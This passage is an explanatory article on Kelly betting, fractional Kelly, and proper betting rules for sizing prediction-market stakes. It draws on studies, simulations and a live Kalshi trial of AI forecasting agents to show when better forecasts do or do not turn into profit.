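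*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) uses a simulation to show the range of results. Each bettor started with 1,000 dollars and made 700 bets, each with a chance of winning between 19% and 57%. Every bet returned 1.14 dollars on average for each dollar staked, and the bettors knew the true probabilities. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs.

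| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final bankroll | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Highest | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Lowest | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

Full Kelly did better than half Kelly in the typical run and far better in the best ones. But even though every estimate was correct, 13% of its runs failed to make a profit after 700 favourable bets, nearly three times as many as with half Kelly, and the worst run lost 98% of the money.

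### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades against Kelly's rule as general advice. He objected that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is right only for people with logarithmic utility, where utility means how much a person values a given amount of wealth. For them, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars is worth as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Many people are more cautious than that, and some are less.

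Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 article, grants that the Kelly bettor will almost surely beat him if the number of bets is large enough. But he argues that he might still reasonably prefer his own strategy, because the Kelly bettor does badly in the remaining cases and Samuelson might care a great deal about those.

In letters to Ziemba, he made the point with three imaginary investors. A share either quadruples in value or loses three quarters of it, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. Dick has logarithmic utility and puts half his money in the share, which is the Kelly stake. Tom is bolder. His utility is the square root of wealth, and he puts in everything. Harriet, who is more cautious than Dick, has utility equal to −1 divided by wealth and puts in two ninths.

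If Harriet copies Dick, she ends up with either 2.5 or 0.625 times her wealth. The average of 1/wealth is then (0.4 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = 1, the same as if she had kept her money in cash. By her standards, Dick's strategy is therefore no better than cash, and she prefers her own, which is as good as a certain gain of 11%. She would still prefer it however many times she repeated the gamble and however likely Dick was to end up ahead of her.

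Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He cites a reply from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who agreed that an investor who cares about final wealth may do better with another rule, however long the game. But Markowitz argued that for an investor who cares about the rate of growth achieved, Kelly's rule becomes optimal as the game gets longer. He also thought that a cautious investor should not stake more than Kelly recommends, because doing so adds volatility in the short run and almost surely adds no growth in the long run. Tom's strategy, for example, typically produces no growth, because one gain and one loss multiply his wealth by 4 × 0.25 = 1.

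*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that compounding, rather than taste, is the reason to use the logarithm. When gains compound, the expected change in the logarithm of wealth is the growth rate that one person experiences over time, whereas expected money is an average across many people who each bet once. There is some evidence that people respond to this difference. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices were close to logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and close to maximising expected money when they were added to it.

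These arguments explain why the logarithm measures growth, but Samuelson was right that they don't give Harriet a reason to want the fastest growth. An agent betting someone else's money therefore can't work out the right stake from p and q alone. It also needs to know how much risk the owner is willing to take. The Kelly fraction is more useful as an upper limit, since only someone bolder than Dick would want to stake more.

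Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin*, shows that half Kelly is only sometimes a good approximation to the best stake for someone with Harriet's tastes. His formula gives her a stake of 12.4% of her wealth on the 40-cent contract, almost exactly half Kelly. On a 10-cent contract with a 30% chance of paying out, it gives 8.8%, while half Kelly would be 11.1%.

### Betting on a coin known to be biased

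All of this assumes that the bettor knows the true probability. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people bet when they do. They gave 61 people, mostly students of economics or finance and young professionals at finance firms, 25 dollars each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions said in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Participants could bet any part of their balance on heads or tails at even money and keep their final balance, up to 250 dollars. They learned of this limit only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

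Under Kelly's rule, a player bets 20% of the balance on heads every time, which is 5 dollars at first, then 6 after a win or 4 after a loss. Haghani and Dewey calculated that a player with time for about 300 flips who consistently staked between 10% and 20% had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit. The chance was about 70% for a player who staked 5% or 40%.

Only 21% of the participants got there, and 28% went bust, meaning they ended with less than 2 dollars. The average payout was 91 dollars. The average bet was 15% of the balance, which would have been a good stake if people had kept to it, but most varied their bets erratically. Eighteen of the 61 staked everything on a single flip at some point. Some increased their bets after losses, and two thirds bet on tails at least once. Those who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so after a run of heads, as if tails were due.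 Disbelief in the bias explains little of this, since 75% of those who answered a follow-up question said they believed the coin was biased as described.

The limit on winnings makes Kelly's rule only a rough guide to the best strategy here. The participants may also have taken more risks with 25 free dollars than with their savings, but that doesn't explain why some bet on tails, which had a lower chance of winning at the same odds. Only five had heard of Kelly's rule, and two of those still did poorly. One barely doubled his money, and the other only broke even after about 100 flips.

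## How much to stake when the estimate may be wrong

Kelly's formula treats the agent's estimate as correct, so an error in the estimate leads to the wrong stake. In the running example, an agent that puts the chance at 55% stakes 25% of its bankroll on the 40-cent contract. If the true probability is 47.5%, the real edge is half the apparent edge and the correct stake is 12.5%, so the agent is unknowingly staking double the Kelly fraction.

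### Why overbetting costs more than underbetting

By the formula c(2 − c) from the previous section, staking one and a half times the correct Kelly fraction keeps about 75% of the maximum growth rate, the same as half Kelly, and staking double keeps none. Staking moderately too much therefore reduces growth about as much as staking moderately too little, but it is much riskier. The chance of ever losing half the starting bankroll is 79% at one and a half times Kelly, compared with 12.5% at half Kelly.

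When the errors are larger, staking too much also hurts growth more than staking too little. At worst, an agent that stakes too little bets nothing and keeps its money. An agent that stakes three times the Kelly amount shrinks its bankroll three times as fast as the correct stake would have grown it.

The table gives the exact growth rate per bet in the running example, before costs. In every row, the agent estimates the chance at 55%.

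| True probability | Full Kelly (stakes 25%) | Half Kelly (12.5%) | Quarter Kelly (6.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +4.57% | +3.44% | +2.02% |
| 0.475 | +0.02% | +1.15% | +0.87% |
| 0.40 | −4.52% | −1.14% | −0.29% |

Compared with full Kelly, half Kelly lowers the agent's growth by 1.1 points per bet if the agent is right, but reduces its loss by 3.4 points per bet if the market is right.

Suppose the agent considers the three true probabilities equally likely. For any given stake, the growth rate is a straight-line function of the true probability, so the agent can average each column. The average growth rate per bet is 0.02% at full Kelly and 1.15% at half Kelly. Half Kelly does best because its stake, 12.5%, is the Kelly fraction for 47.5%, the average of the three probabilities. The best stake depends only on that average, not on how widely the probabilities spread around it.

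*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* gives a simple version for bets near even odds. The paper shows that if the true probability is 0.5 + δ, the best stake is 2δ and the growth rate is 2δ². If the agent misjudges the edge by e and stakes accordingly, the growth rate becomes

2δ² − 2e²,

as long as the agent still sees an edge to bet on. The bankroll therefore grows only if the error is smaller than the edge. An agent with a real edge of 2 points that overestimates it by 3 will lose money in the long run, even though it is betting on the right side.

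### Fractional Kelly as an average with the price

Bettors usually defend fractional Kelly as a way to reduce risk or as protection against a bad estimate. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, found a more exact interpretation. Suppose the agent replaces its estimate with a blend that puts weight α on its own number and the rest on the price:

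blend = αp + (1 − α)q.

Subtracting the price leaves α(p − q), so full Kelly on the blend is

(blend − q) ÷ (1 − q) = α × (p − q) ÷ (1 − q).

This is α times the original Kelly fraction. The same algebra works for a bet on No. At a market price of 40%, half Kelly on an estimate of 55% is the same bet as full Kelly on 47.5%, and quarter Kelly is the same as full Kelly on 43.75%. An agent that always stakes a quarter of Kelly in effect gives the price three times as much weight as its own estimate.

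The equivalence no longer holds when the agent pays a spread and a fee. In the running example, a contract with a midpoint of 40 cents cost about 43.7 cents in total. An agent that gives its own estimate a weight of 20% has a blended estimate of 43%, which is below the cost, so it should not buy. But if it stakes a fifth of the Kelly fraction calculated from its raw estimate, it will put 4% of its bankroll on a bet that it should expect to lose money on. Fractional Kelly reduces the size of a bet but never cancels it, so the agent should blend first and then compare the result with the full cost.

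### How much weight the agent's own estimate deserves

The right weight depends on how large the market's errors usually are compared with the agent's. Let m be the true mispricing, p* − q, and let e be the agent's error, p − p*. The apparent edge is their sum, m + e. Suppose that both average zero across many contracts, that they are unrelated, and that their typical sizes (standard deviations) are s and τ. If the agent uses α(m + e) as its guess at the mispricing, the average squared error of that guess is

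(1 − α)²s² + α²τ².

This is smallest when

α = s² ÷ (s² + τ²).

If both errors follow bell curves, multiplying an apparent edge by α gives exactly the average mispricing for edges of that size. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its squared typical error, and α is the agent's share of the combined precision. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same formula by treating the agent's and the market's estimates as two independent noisy measurements of one probability.

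Suppose prices in some market are typically off by 2 points and the agent is typically off by 8. Then α, the weight on the agent's estimate, is 2² ÷ (2² + 8²), or about 6%. When the agent disagrees with the price by 15 points, it should expect a real edge of about 0.9 points. The Kelly stake falls from 25% of the bankroll to 1.5%, and even that is too much, because the spread and fee came to 3.7 cents, which is more than the expected edge. If prices were typically off by 8 points, as they might be in a neglected market, α would be one half for the same agent.

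Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives the same fraction for trading strategies and shows that full Kelly on the raw estimate has negative expected growth whenever τ is larger than s. If s is 2 points and τ is 8, full Kelly on 40-cent contracts loses about 1.2% of the bankroll per bet. After 100 bets, the agent would typically have less than a third of its bankroll left. Staking the correct 6% of Kelly would have earned about half a percent over the same 100 bets, before costs.

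The bell curves are a strong assumption, because they imply that a large disagreement should get the same weight as a small one. If prices are usually accurate but occasionally fail to reflect an announcement, a large disagreement could warrant more weight. But an agent that occasionally misreads a contract's terms will also produce large disagreements, and those should get almost no weight.

According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, an agent that has seen t independent trials of an event and thinks the market has seen t′ should give its own estimate a weight of t ÷ (t + t′). An agent that has seen ten comparable cases and thinks the market has seen ninety would use a tenth of Kelly. But as with Ann and Ben's coin, the agent cannot work out t′ from the price. They also note that the weight should be zero among fully rational traders, because of the no-trade theorem. In ProbabilitySports, an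 online contest they mention, 99.7% of participants did worse than the plain average of everyone's forecasts.

People who pick a weight by intuition can weight the forecast generously. *Never Go Full Kelly* quotes a blogger, Zvi, who would estimate roughly 80% if, in 2024, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave one side a 90% chance and the market gave it 62%. That puts a weight of 64% on the model. His Kelly stake would still be 47% of his bankroll, compared with 74% for someone who fully believed the model.

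The measured weights for AI forecasters vary a lot. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, averaged the forecasts of four models and blended the result with the market price. At the last point when it took forecasts, the models alone had a Brier score of 0.219, an equal blend scored 0.189, a blend with 20% on the models scored 0.179, and the market alone scored 0.176. The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight, so these four scores imply that the best weight on the models was zero. The average of the four models did no better than the best single model.

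*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found the model's estimates more useful. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but the best blend of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either. On another set of market questions, where the system was more accurate than the price, its fitted weight was 0.87, with a margin of error from 0.42 to 1.00. That range corresponds to stakes from less than half Kelly to full Kelly.

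An agent can measure its own weight from forecasts that have settled, whether or not it bet on them:

α = sum of (p − q)(outcome − q) ÷ sum of (p − q)².

This weight would have given the lowest Brier score. But single outcomes are very noisy. If the agent's estimates typically differ from prices near 40 cents by 8 points, it needs almost 4,000 independent forecasts to bring the standard error of α down to 0.1. A new agent has far fewer, so its weight is mostly a guess.

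Beygelzimer and colleagues propose a way to start anyway. The agent begins with a weight of one half and raises or lowers it after each result. This is the same as putting half the bankroll in an account for full Kelly bets, leaving the other half in cash, and never moving money between them. With 1,000 dollars and the running example, a win turns the betting account's 500 dollars into 687.50, so the weight rises to 58%. A loss leaves 375 dollars, and the weight falls to 43%. The agent can never lose more than half its original bankroll, and it always has at least half of what full Kelly would have given it. But a lucky start will raise the agent's stakes, and it can then lose everything it won.

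### Benter's racing system

William Benter and his partner Alan Woods lost $120,000 in their first season of using a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong. At a racetrack, the winning bettors share the losers' money, so the odds reflect how the public has bet, much as a market price does. *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008) describes a method for combining a model's estimates with the probabilities implied by the public odds.

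The method works with the logarithm of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability x are x ÷ (1 − x). With only two outcomes, it amounts to

ln(blended odds) = a × ln(model's odds) + b × ln(public's odds),

with a and b fitted to past races. When the probabilities are moderate, this is close to a plain average. With equal weights of one half, estimates of 55% and 40% combine to 47.4%. For outsiders the difference is large. If the model gives a horse 10% and the public gives it 1%, the plain average is 5.5%, but the log-odds blend is 3.2%. Half Kelly corresponds to the plain average, so it would stake about twice as much on that horse as full Kelly on the log-odds blend.

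Benter then staked only part of the Kelly fraction. Grady and colleagues report that he did this to make the system less sensitive to errors in its estimates. He also limited his bets because his own money shifted the odds against him, as any agent's would in a small market.

### Shrinking the stake

In *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Baker and McHale (2013) reduce the stake rather than adjust the estimate. They hold the true probability fixed, let the bettor's estimate vary around it, and look for the fraction of the Kelly stake that gives the highest average growth in the bankroll.

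To see why a cut helps, suppose that the true probability in the running example is 55% and that the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 45% or 65%, so it is right on average. With full Kelly, the agent stakes 8% of its bankroll in the first case and 42% in the second, but the correct stake is 25% in both. Its growth rate averages 2.5% per bet, little more than half the rate with correct stakes. Cutting every stake to 70% of Kelly raises the average to 3.2%, because growth falls a little when the estimate is low and rises much more when it is high.

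Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, reproduced their calculation for an even-money bet with a true probability of 70%. With a typical error of 20 points, the best stake was about half Kelly. With a typical error of 5 points, it was nearly full Kelly. Baker and McHale also proved that under their assumptions some cut is always best, provided the bettor can take either side. A simple approximation to the best share is

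edge² ÷ (edge² + error²),

which gives 50% and 94% in Morse's two cases. Baker and McHale tested cuts of this kind in simulations and on tennis betting data, and found an improvement over plain Kelly in both.

Baker and McHale's formula looks like the precision weight, but it uses the agent's edge on this particular bet instead of the typical mispricing across the market. The agent doesn't know its real edge, so it has to use its apparent one. With an apparent edge of 15 points and a typical error of 8, the formula gives a stake of 78% of Kelly. For the same agent, in a market where prices are typically off by 2 points, the precision weight was 6%. The formula cuts the stake least when the disagreement is largest, and in an accurate market those are the bets where the agent has probably made its largest mistakes.

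Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, replayed 58 trades that an AI agent had proposed on Polymarket, using the same forecasts and prices with different stakes. Staking a flat 10 dollars per trade lost 10.7% of the money staked, while dividing the same total in proportion to the apparent edge lost 55.5%. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But in a filtered set of 42 trades, quarter Kelly, which also stakes more when the apparent edge is larger, gained 15.9%, while flat stakes lost 4.7%. With so few trades, a handful of outcomes can decide these comparisons.

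For statistical models, Li gives a way to estimate the necessary cut from the amount of fitting. Suppose a model has d fitted parameters and n independent observations, and the best possible forecast would earn an average gain of ρ standard deviations per observation. The stake should then be at most

1 ÷ (1 + d/(ρ²n))

of Kelly. If ρ is 0.1 and there are 1,000 observations, ten parameters bring the limit down to half Kelly. Nobody can make a comparable count for a language model's judgement about next month's inflation, so the size of its errors has to come from its record.

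There is no single correct amount by which to cut the stake. *Modified Kelly Criteria* arrived at smaller stakes than Kelly's in the cases it studied, but how much smaller depended heavily on how the analyst chose to penalise errors.

### The dispute over "Never Go Full Kelly"

*Never Go Full Kelly* used Baker and McHale's result to argue that a bettor who is uncertain about a probability should always stake less than Kelly. In the comments, Abram objected on Bayesian grounds that an agent that values money logarithmically should stake full Kelly on its best estimate, say 55%, if that estimate already reflects everything it knows. Doubts about the model may be a reason to lower the estimate, but not to stake less than Kelly on the lowered estimate. An agent whose 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time should start forecasting 60% and bet on that.

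The growth rate is linear in p*, so the best stake depends only on the average of the agent's beliefs about p*. This supports Abram.

The post's author replied that overestimates do more damage than underestimates, even for a calibrated forecaster. Someone who always says 50% may be perfectly calibrated and still should not bet. Abram answered that this person should not bet because the other side knows more, which is a reason to update on the other side's price. In his view, Baker and McHale argue from a "God's-eye view" in which the true probability is already known, while a bettor has only the estimate and has to consider what the true probability might be. Morse had a similar reservation, and thought the method was neither properly Bayesian nor properly frequentist.

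Both sides have the mathematics right, but they disagree about what the agent has already done with its estimate. Full Kelly is correct only if events happen 55% of the time when the agent says 55% *and the price is 40 cents*. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this, because it ignores the price. For example, the calibrated base-rate forecaster from the first section would typically lose nearly 90% of its bankroll in ten bets at full Kelly.

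An agent that has already updated on the price and on its own error rate should therefore stake the full Kelly amount implied by its updated estimate, if it values money logarithmically. The author largely accepts this, and describes the cuts as "a means to achieving a more optimal full Kelly". The warning in the post's title applies to agents that have not made those updates, including any agent that asks a language model for a probability and puts the answer straight into Kelly's formula.

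Abram did not recommend full Kelly in practice either. He thought it was too high in some sense, but he did not think uncertainty about the probability explained why. Samuelson's objection is a better explanation, since many people are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies.

### Correcting for the same error twice

Lowering the estimate and reducing the stake can be the same correction, so it is easy to make it twice. Li warns that someone who has already shrunk the estimate and then takes a fraction of Kelly "shrinks twice". Suppose the agent's estimate should get a weight of one half. The agent blends its 55% with the price to get 47.5%, and the correct stake is 12.5%. If it then takes half Kelly because its estimate might be wrong, it stakes 6.25%, and its growth rate falls from 1.15% to 0.87%. The proportional loss is greater when the weight is small. An agent that applies a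 6% weight twice keeps only about 11% of the growth it could have had.

The agent's estimate may already have been adjusted towards the market price. Wang and colleagues use quarter Kelly because the probability "is itself an estimate", but one version of their forecaster already combines the model's estimate with the market price. A language model that searches the news may also come across the price and move its estimate towards it. If its own evidence suggested 70% and it settled on 55% after seeing a price of 40%, it has already averaged the two, and averaging again would be a mistake. A weight fitted to past forecasts avoids this problem, as long as the agent still makes its forecasts in the same way.

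Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, tested several staking rules on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse. The model that estimated each horse's chance already included the public odds. Starting from 500, full Kelly ended with an average of 1,038 and half Kelly with 743. A third rule, which accounted for the model's uncertainty about each horse, did best with 1,244, and made larger bets on about half as many races. This suggests that once the odds are in the model, reducing every stake by the same fraction can be worse than not reducing stakes at all, and that it is better to reduce them where the estimate is weakest. But the comparison favours bold staking, because it uses average final wealth, it assumes that bettors see the final odds before they bet, and Metel fitted the model and simulated the bets within the same groups of races.

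An agent can reasonably correct for error and also stake less because its owner dislikes large losses. These are separate decisions, and *Never Go Full Kelly* recommends both. In the running example, the blend might reduce the stake to 12.5%, and the owner's caution might halve it again to 6.25%. The agent should record the reason for each cut so that nobody later removes one as a duplicate or adds a third.

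If the agent cannot tell whether its estimate already takes the price into account, the smaller stake is safer. When the right weight is one half, correcting for the price twice still leaves about three quarters of the possible growth, while not correcting at all leaves almost none.

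## Why the more accurate forecaster can still lose money

An agent can forecast better than the market on average and still lose money if it puts too much of its money in the contracts it gets wrong. Suppose two contracts look cheap to it. Yes on contract A costs 50 cents, and the agent correctly puts the chance at 70%. Yes on contract B costs 5 cents, and the agent puts the chance at 10%, but the true probability is 2%. The agent is the better forecaster over the two contracts, with an average Brier score of 0.118 against the market's 0.135.

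If the agent puts 5 dollars on each, it gets 10 contracts of A and 100 of B. On average it gains 20 cents on each A and loses 3 cents on each B, so it makes 2 dollars on A and loses 3 dollars on B, a net loss of 10 cents per dollar staked. The Brier score counts each forecast once, but the same stake buys ten times as many contracts of B as of A.

The agent could instead buy contracts in proportion to p − q, four of A for each one of B. Forty of A and ten of B cost 20.50 dollars and earn 7.70 dollars on average, a return of 38%. The agent still loses money on B, but it holds only ten of those contracts.

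### Proper betting

In July 2026, researchers published a general version of this rule, which they call proper betting. It starts from a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that forecasters optimise on average by giving their honest probability. The Brier and log scores are both proper, and each has a matching rule for how many contracts to buy. For the Brier score and a yes/no contract, the agent buys 2(p − q) contracts, or any fixed multiple of that, and buys No when the number is negative. Its average profit is

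2(p − q)(p* − q) = [(q − p*)² − (p − p*)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the score gap, the market's average Brier score minus the agent's. The last term is the divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the price. With forty contracts of A and ten of B, $3.45 of the profit comes from the score gap and $4.25 from the divergence. The equation also holds if we replace p* with the actual outcome, 1 or 0, so an agent can split the profit on its past bets the same way.

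The divergence is never negative, so an agent with a better average Brier score than the market makes money on average if it can buy everything at the quoted price. A third term, the liquidity loss, is subtracted to account for the higher prices the agent pays on large orders.

Suppose the price in the running example rises steadily from 40 to 55 cents as the agent buys. The agent then pays 47.5 cents on average, and the liquidity loss cancels the divergence. The agent makes money only if the true probability is above 47.5%, which means its estimate was closer to the truth than the original price was. The two terms always cancel in prediction markets that use an automated market maker, a program that sells contracts at prices set by a formula. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, where a small order barely moves the price, so a small trader can keep most of the divergence.

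Proper betting is also provably the only strategy, apart from changes in its overall scale, that guarantees an average profit to anyone who beats the market's score. For any other strategy, there is a case where the forecaster has the better score but loses money on average. This matters little for a single yes/no contract, because a forecaster who is closer to the truth than the market price must be on the right side of that price, and any stake on that side has a positive average profit. It matters more when an event has three or more possible outcomes.

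The guarantee covers average profit and not the growth rate, so it does not say how much of the bankroll to stake.

### A better Brier score and a losing Kelly bet

Take an election with three candidates. The agent agrees with the market about Adams but thinks that Brown is overpriced and Clark underpriced.

| Candidate | Market price | Agent's estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
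| Brown | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Clark | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The agent's squared errors against the true probabilities add up to 0.054 and the market's to 0.060, so the agent has the better Brier score. If the agent is a Kelly bettor with 1,000 dollars, it divides the money among the candidates in proportion to its own probabilities, which buys 1,000 contracts on Adams, 889 on Brown and 2,000 on Clark. A set of one contract on each candidate always pays a dollar, so 889 sets are equivalent to cash, and only the remaining 111 contracts on Adams and 1,111 on Clark are at risk. On average, the agent gains 21 dollars on Adams and loses 44 on Clark, for a net loss of 23 dollars.

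A forecaster who uses proper betting with the Brier score buys only two contracts on Clark for each one on Adams. This costs 60 cents and earns 11 cents on average.

The result is consistent with the growth identity, because the agent beats the market only on the Brier score. Under that identity, a Kelly bettor's growth rate equals the market's average log score minus the bettor's own. The log score depends on ratios, so giving Brown 11% less probability than the market did worsens the agent's score in the 30% of cases where Brown wins. The agent also gave Clark twice the market's probability, but that helps only in the 1% of cases where Clark wins. Overall, its log score is worse by 0.028, so its bankroll shrinks by about 2.8% per bet. The version of proper betting that matches the log score also loses money, buying about seven contracts on Clark for each one on Adams.

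An agent with a record of forecasts should therefore check which score it beats the market on before it chooses a staking rule, because a better Brier score alone does not justify Kelly stakes.

### Profit without better accuracy

A bettor who forecasts worse than the market can also profit from the divergence term. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) gives the example of a bettor who puts an outcome at 90% when the bookmaker's odds imply 50% and the true probability is 60%. The bettor's estimate is three times as far from the truth as the bookmaker's. A flat stake still earns 20% on average, although the bettor expects 80%. Full Kelly staking based on the bettor's estimate would put 80% of the bankroll on each bet and shrink it very quickly.

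Hubáček and Šír argue that a bettor only has to know whether the price is too high or too low, which is easier than knowing the true value. If the true value, the price and the estimate were three unrelated random numbers, the bettor would bet on the correct side two thirds of the time. Real prices are much more accurate than random numbers, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

In the earlier example, prices are typically off by 2 points and the agent is typically off by 8. If the two errors are unrelated and follow bell curves, the agent is on the right side about 58% of the time. When it buys 2(p − q) contracts, the average score gap is −0.0060 and the average divergence is +0.0068, which leaves an average profit of 0.0008 dollars per bet. This profit does not depend on the size of the agent's errors, but a noisier agent has to buy more contracts to earn it. In this example, the agent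 earns about 0.6 cents per contract, which is less than the 3.7 cents that the fee and half the spread cost in the running example.

The calculation depends on the agent's errors being unrelated to the market's. Hubáček and Šír therefore propose training a model so that its errors are both small and different from the market's. A model that reproduces the market price exactly never finds a bet, however accurate the price is. This is difficult for a language model that reads the same news as everyone else, because it will tend to be wrong about the same things.

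*Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?* (Wunderlich and Memmert, 2020) uses simulations and data from three sports to show that a bettor can profit without superior accuracy, either systematically or by luck. A profitable record is therefore weak evidence that an agent's probabilities are right. If the agent's owner sees a profit from small flat stakes and switches to full Kelly, the same forecasts may start to lose money.

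Traders can also profit by getting better prices. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* quotes a 2026 paper by Joshua Della Vedova that separates skill at picking the right side from skill at buying at a favourable price. The paper finds that the two skills are nearly independent, and that skill at buying at a favourable price determines which traders make money.

### Proper betting with AI forecasts

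Proper betting's developers tested it in a simulation on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models, counting the same model with different prompts separately. Each model had forecast at least 600 Kalshi and Polymarket events that had since been settled. The simulation used the bid and ask prices from the time of each forecast.

Five of the 18 beat the market price by a statistically significant margin: Gemini 3.1 Pro with two different prompts, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Their advantage was small, between 0.003 and 0.008 on a Brier-type score. The other 13 scored worse than the price, though for two of them the difference could be due to chance. The table shows the five and the best of the rest, with returns per dollar staked.

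| Model and prompt | Advantage over the price | Proper betting | Same-sized bet on every market | One bet per event, on the largest disagreement | Stakes in proportion to (p − q)/(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | +39% | +9% | +9% | +15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29% | +2% | −19% | +12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | +0.0039 | +28% | +2% | −9% | +12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +27% | +4% | −13% | +11% |
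| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +26% | +6% | −33% | +18% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | +17% | +4% | −4% | +8% |

Proper betting here means the version for the Brier score. It had the highest return for all six, and the researchers conclude that it is the only strategy that reliably turns accuracy into profit. That slightly overstates the result, because every return in the last column is also positive. GPT-5.5 (B) made a profit despite forecasting less accurately than the price. Per dollar staked, it lost 15 cents from the score gap and gained 32 cents from the divergence. Four more of the 13 forecasters less accurate than the price made a profit, but by margins that could be luck. The remaining eight lost between 0.2% and 7%.

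The simulation also included full Kelly, which lost nearly everything for four of the five accurate forecasters. For GPT-5.6 Sol it multiplied the bankroll more than twelvefold, with a margin of error that ran from total loss to a gain of over a millionfold. The researchers blame Kelly's sensitivity to errors in the estimate, but how they calculated the stakes may be partly responsible. They give the Kelly fraction as |p − q| ÷ (1 − q) for both sides and let the agent borrow when the stake exceeds its bankroll. The correct fraction for a No bet is (q − p) ÷ q, which can never exceed the bankroll. If a model puts the chance at 22% and the price is 98 cents, the correct stake is 78% of the bankroll, while their formula gives 38 times the bankroll. The five models also beat the market on the log score in this data, so by the growth identity, correctly sized Kelly bets placed one at a time should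 have made money. These results are therefore poor evidence against Kelly's rule itself.

Two forecasters with the same accuracy can earn very different returns. In one experiment, four artificial forecasters all beat the market by the same Brier margin on the same questions, but differed in how often they strongly disagreed with the price and how well they did when they did so. With proper betting for the Brier score, their returns ranged from 38% to 49%. When all four trailed the market by an equal margin, they lost between 30% and 77%. Proper betting for the log score lost less in all four of those cases, because it raises the stake more slowly as the disagreement grows.

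In an earlier set of forecasts by older models, a group of seven that included GPT-5.2 was better calibrated and more accurate than a group of three that included DeepSeek R1. But the group of seven lost 8.6% of the money staked, while the group of three lost 7.2%. The comparison is rough because the two groups forecast different sets of markets.

### A live trial with 200 dollars

The researchers also gave a Gemini 3 agent 200 dollars to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours it checked the open markets, made new forecasts where prices had moved enough, and adjusted its holdings to match the proper bet at the current price. It could therefore profit by predicting price changes, without waiting for the event. It traded in 129 markets, paid 26 dollars in fees and finished with 360.67 dollars, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return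 was 24%.

More than a quarter of the profit came from one market, on whether the US emergency oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, so the price of Yes had fallen to 12 cents. The agent noticed that the official weekly report gives the reserve's level as of 7 a.m. on Friday, and that the government had awarded the first contracts for the release only that same Friday. It sold its No contracts and bought 81 Yes contracts. The report came out the next day, the price of Yes rose to 87 cents, and the agent sold. The agent's reason for buying Yes would pass the test proposed earlier, because a person could check both the cut-off time and the date the government awarded the release contracts.

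The trial shows that the strategy can work with real fees and spreads, but one account over 26 days is weak evidence of what it would earn in general. The researchers say they were not trying to show that it reliably makes a profit. One of them works at Kalshi, which has an interest in people believing that good forecasters can make money there.

The larger simulation has a different weakness, since it assumes that an order never moves the price. One of its most profitable bets was on rainfall in Dallas in January 2026. A No contract cost 5 cents, Gemini 3 put the chance of No at 78%, and the bet returned 1,900%. But the market's prices implied that more than three inches of rain was more likely than more than two, which cannot be true. Prices like that often come from thin trading or outdated offers, and a real agent might have been able to buy only a few contracts before the price jumped.

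### Training a model to be right more often

Accuracy can also mean how often a forecaster picks the right answer, which is even less closely tied to profit. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to use daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators to predict whether the next day would be good, flat or bad for Bitcoin. They trained it first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

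The training made the model significantly more accurate than the untrained version, but the trained model earned a lower return in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues report that the most accurate agent in the study lost 14.8%.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which ignored how far the price moved. A trader who correctly predicts nine daily rises of 1% and then misses a fall of 12% is right 90% of the time but loses about 4%. The explanation is plausible, although *The Losing Winner* covers only one small model and one asset. Its result is compatible with the guarantee for proper betting, which applies to probabilities judged by a proper score. The model was rewarded for picking the right category, so a correct guess that was barely better than chance received the same reward as one that was nearly certain.

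### The same forecasts under different trading rules

Trading rules alone can make a large difference to losses. In the replay of 58 trades by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, betting in proportion to the apparent edge lost about five times as much as betting the same amount each time.

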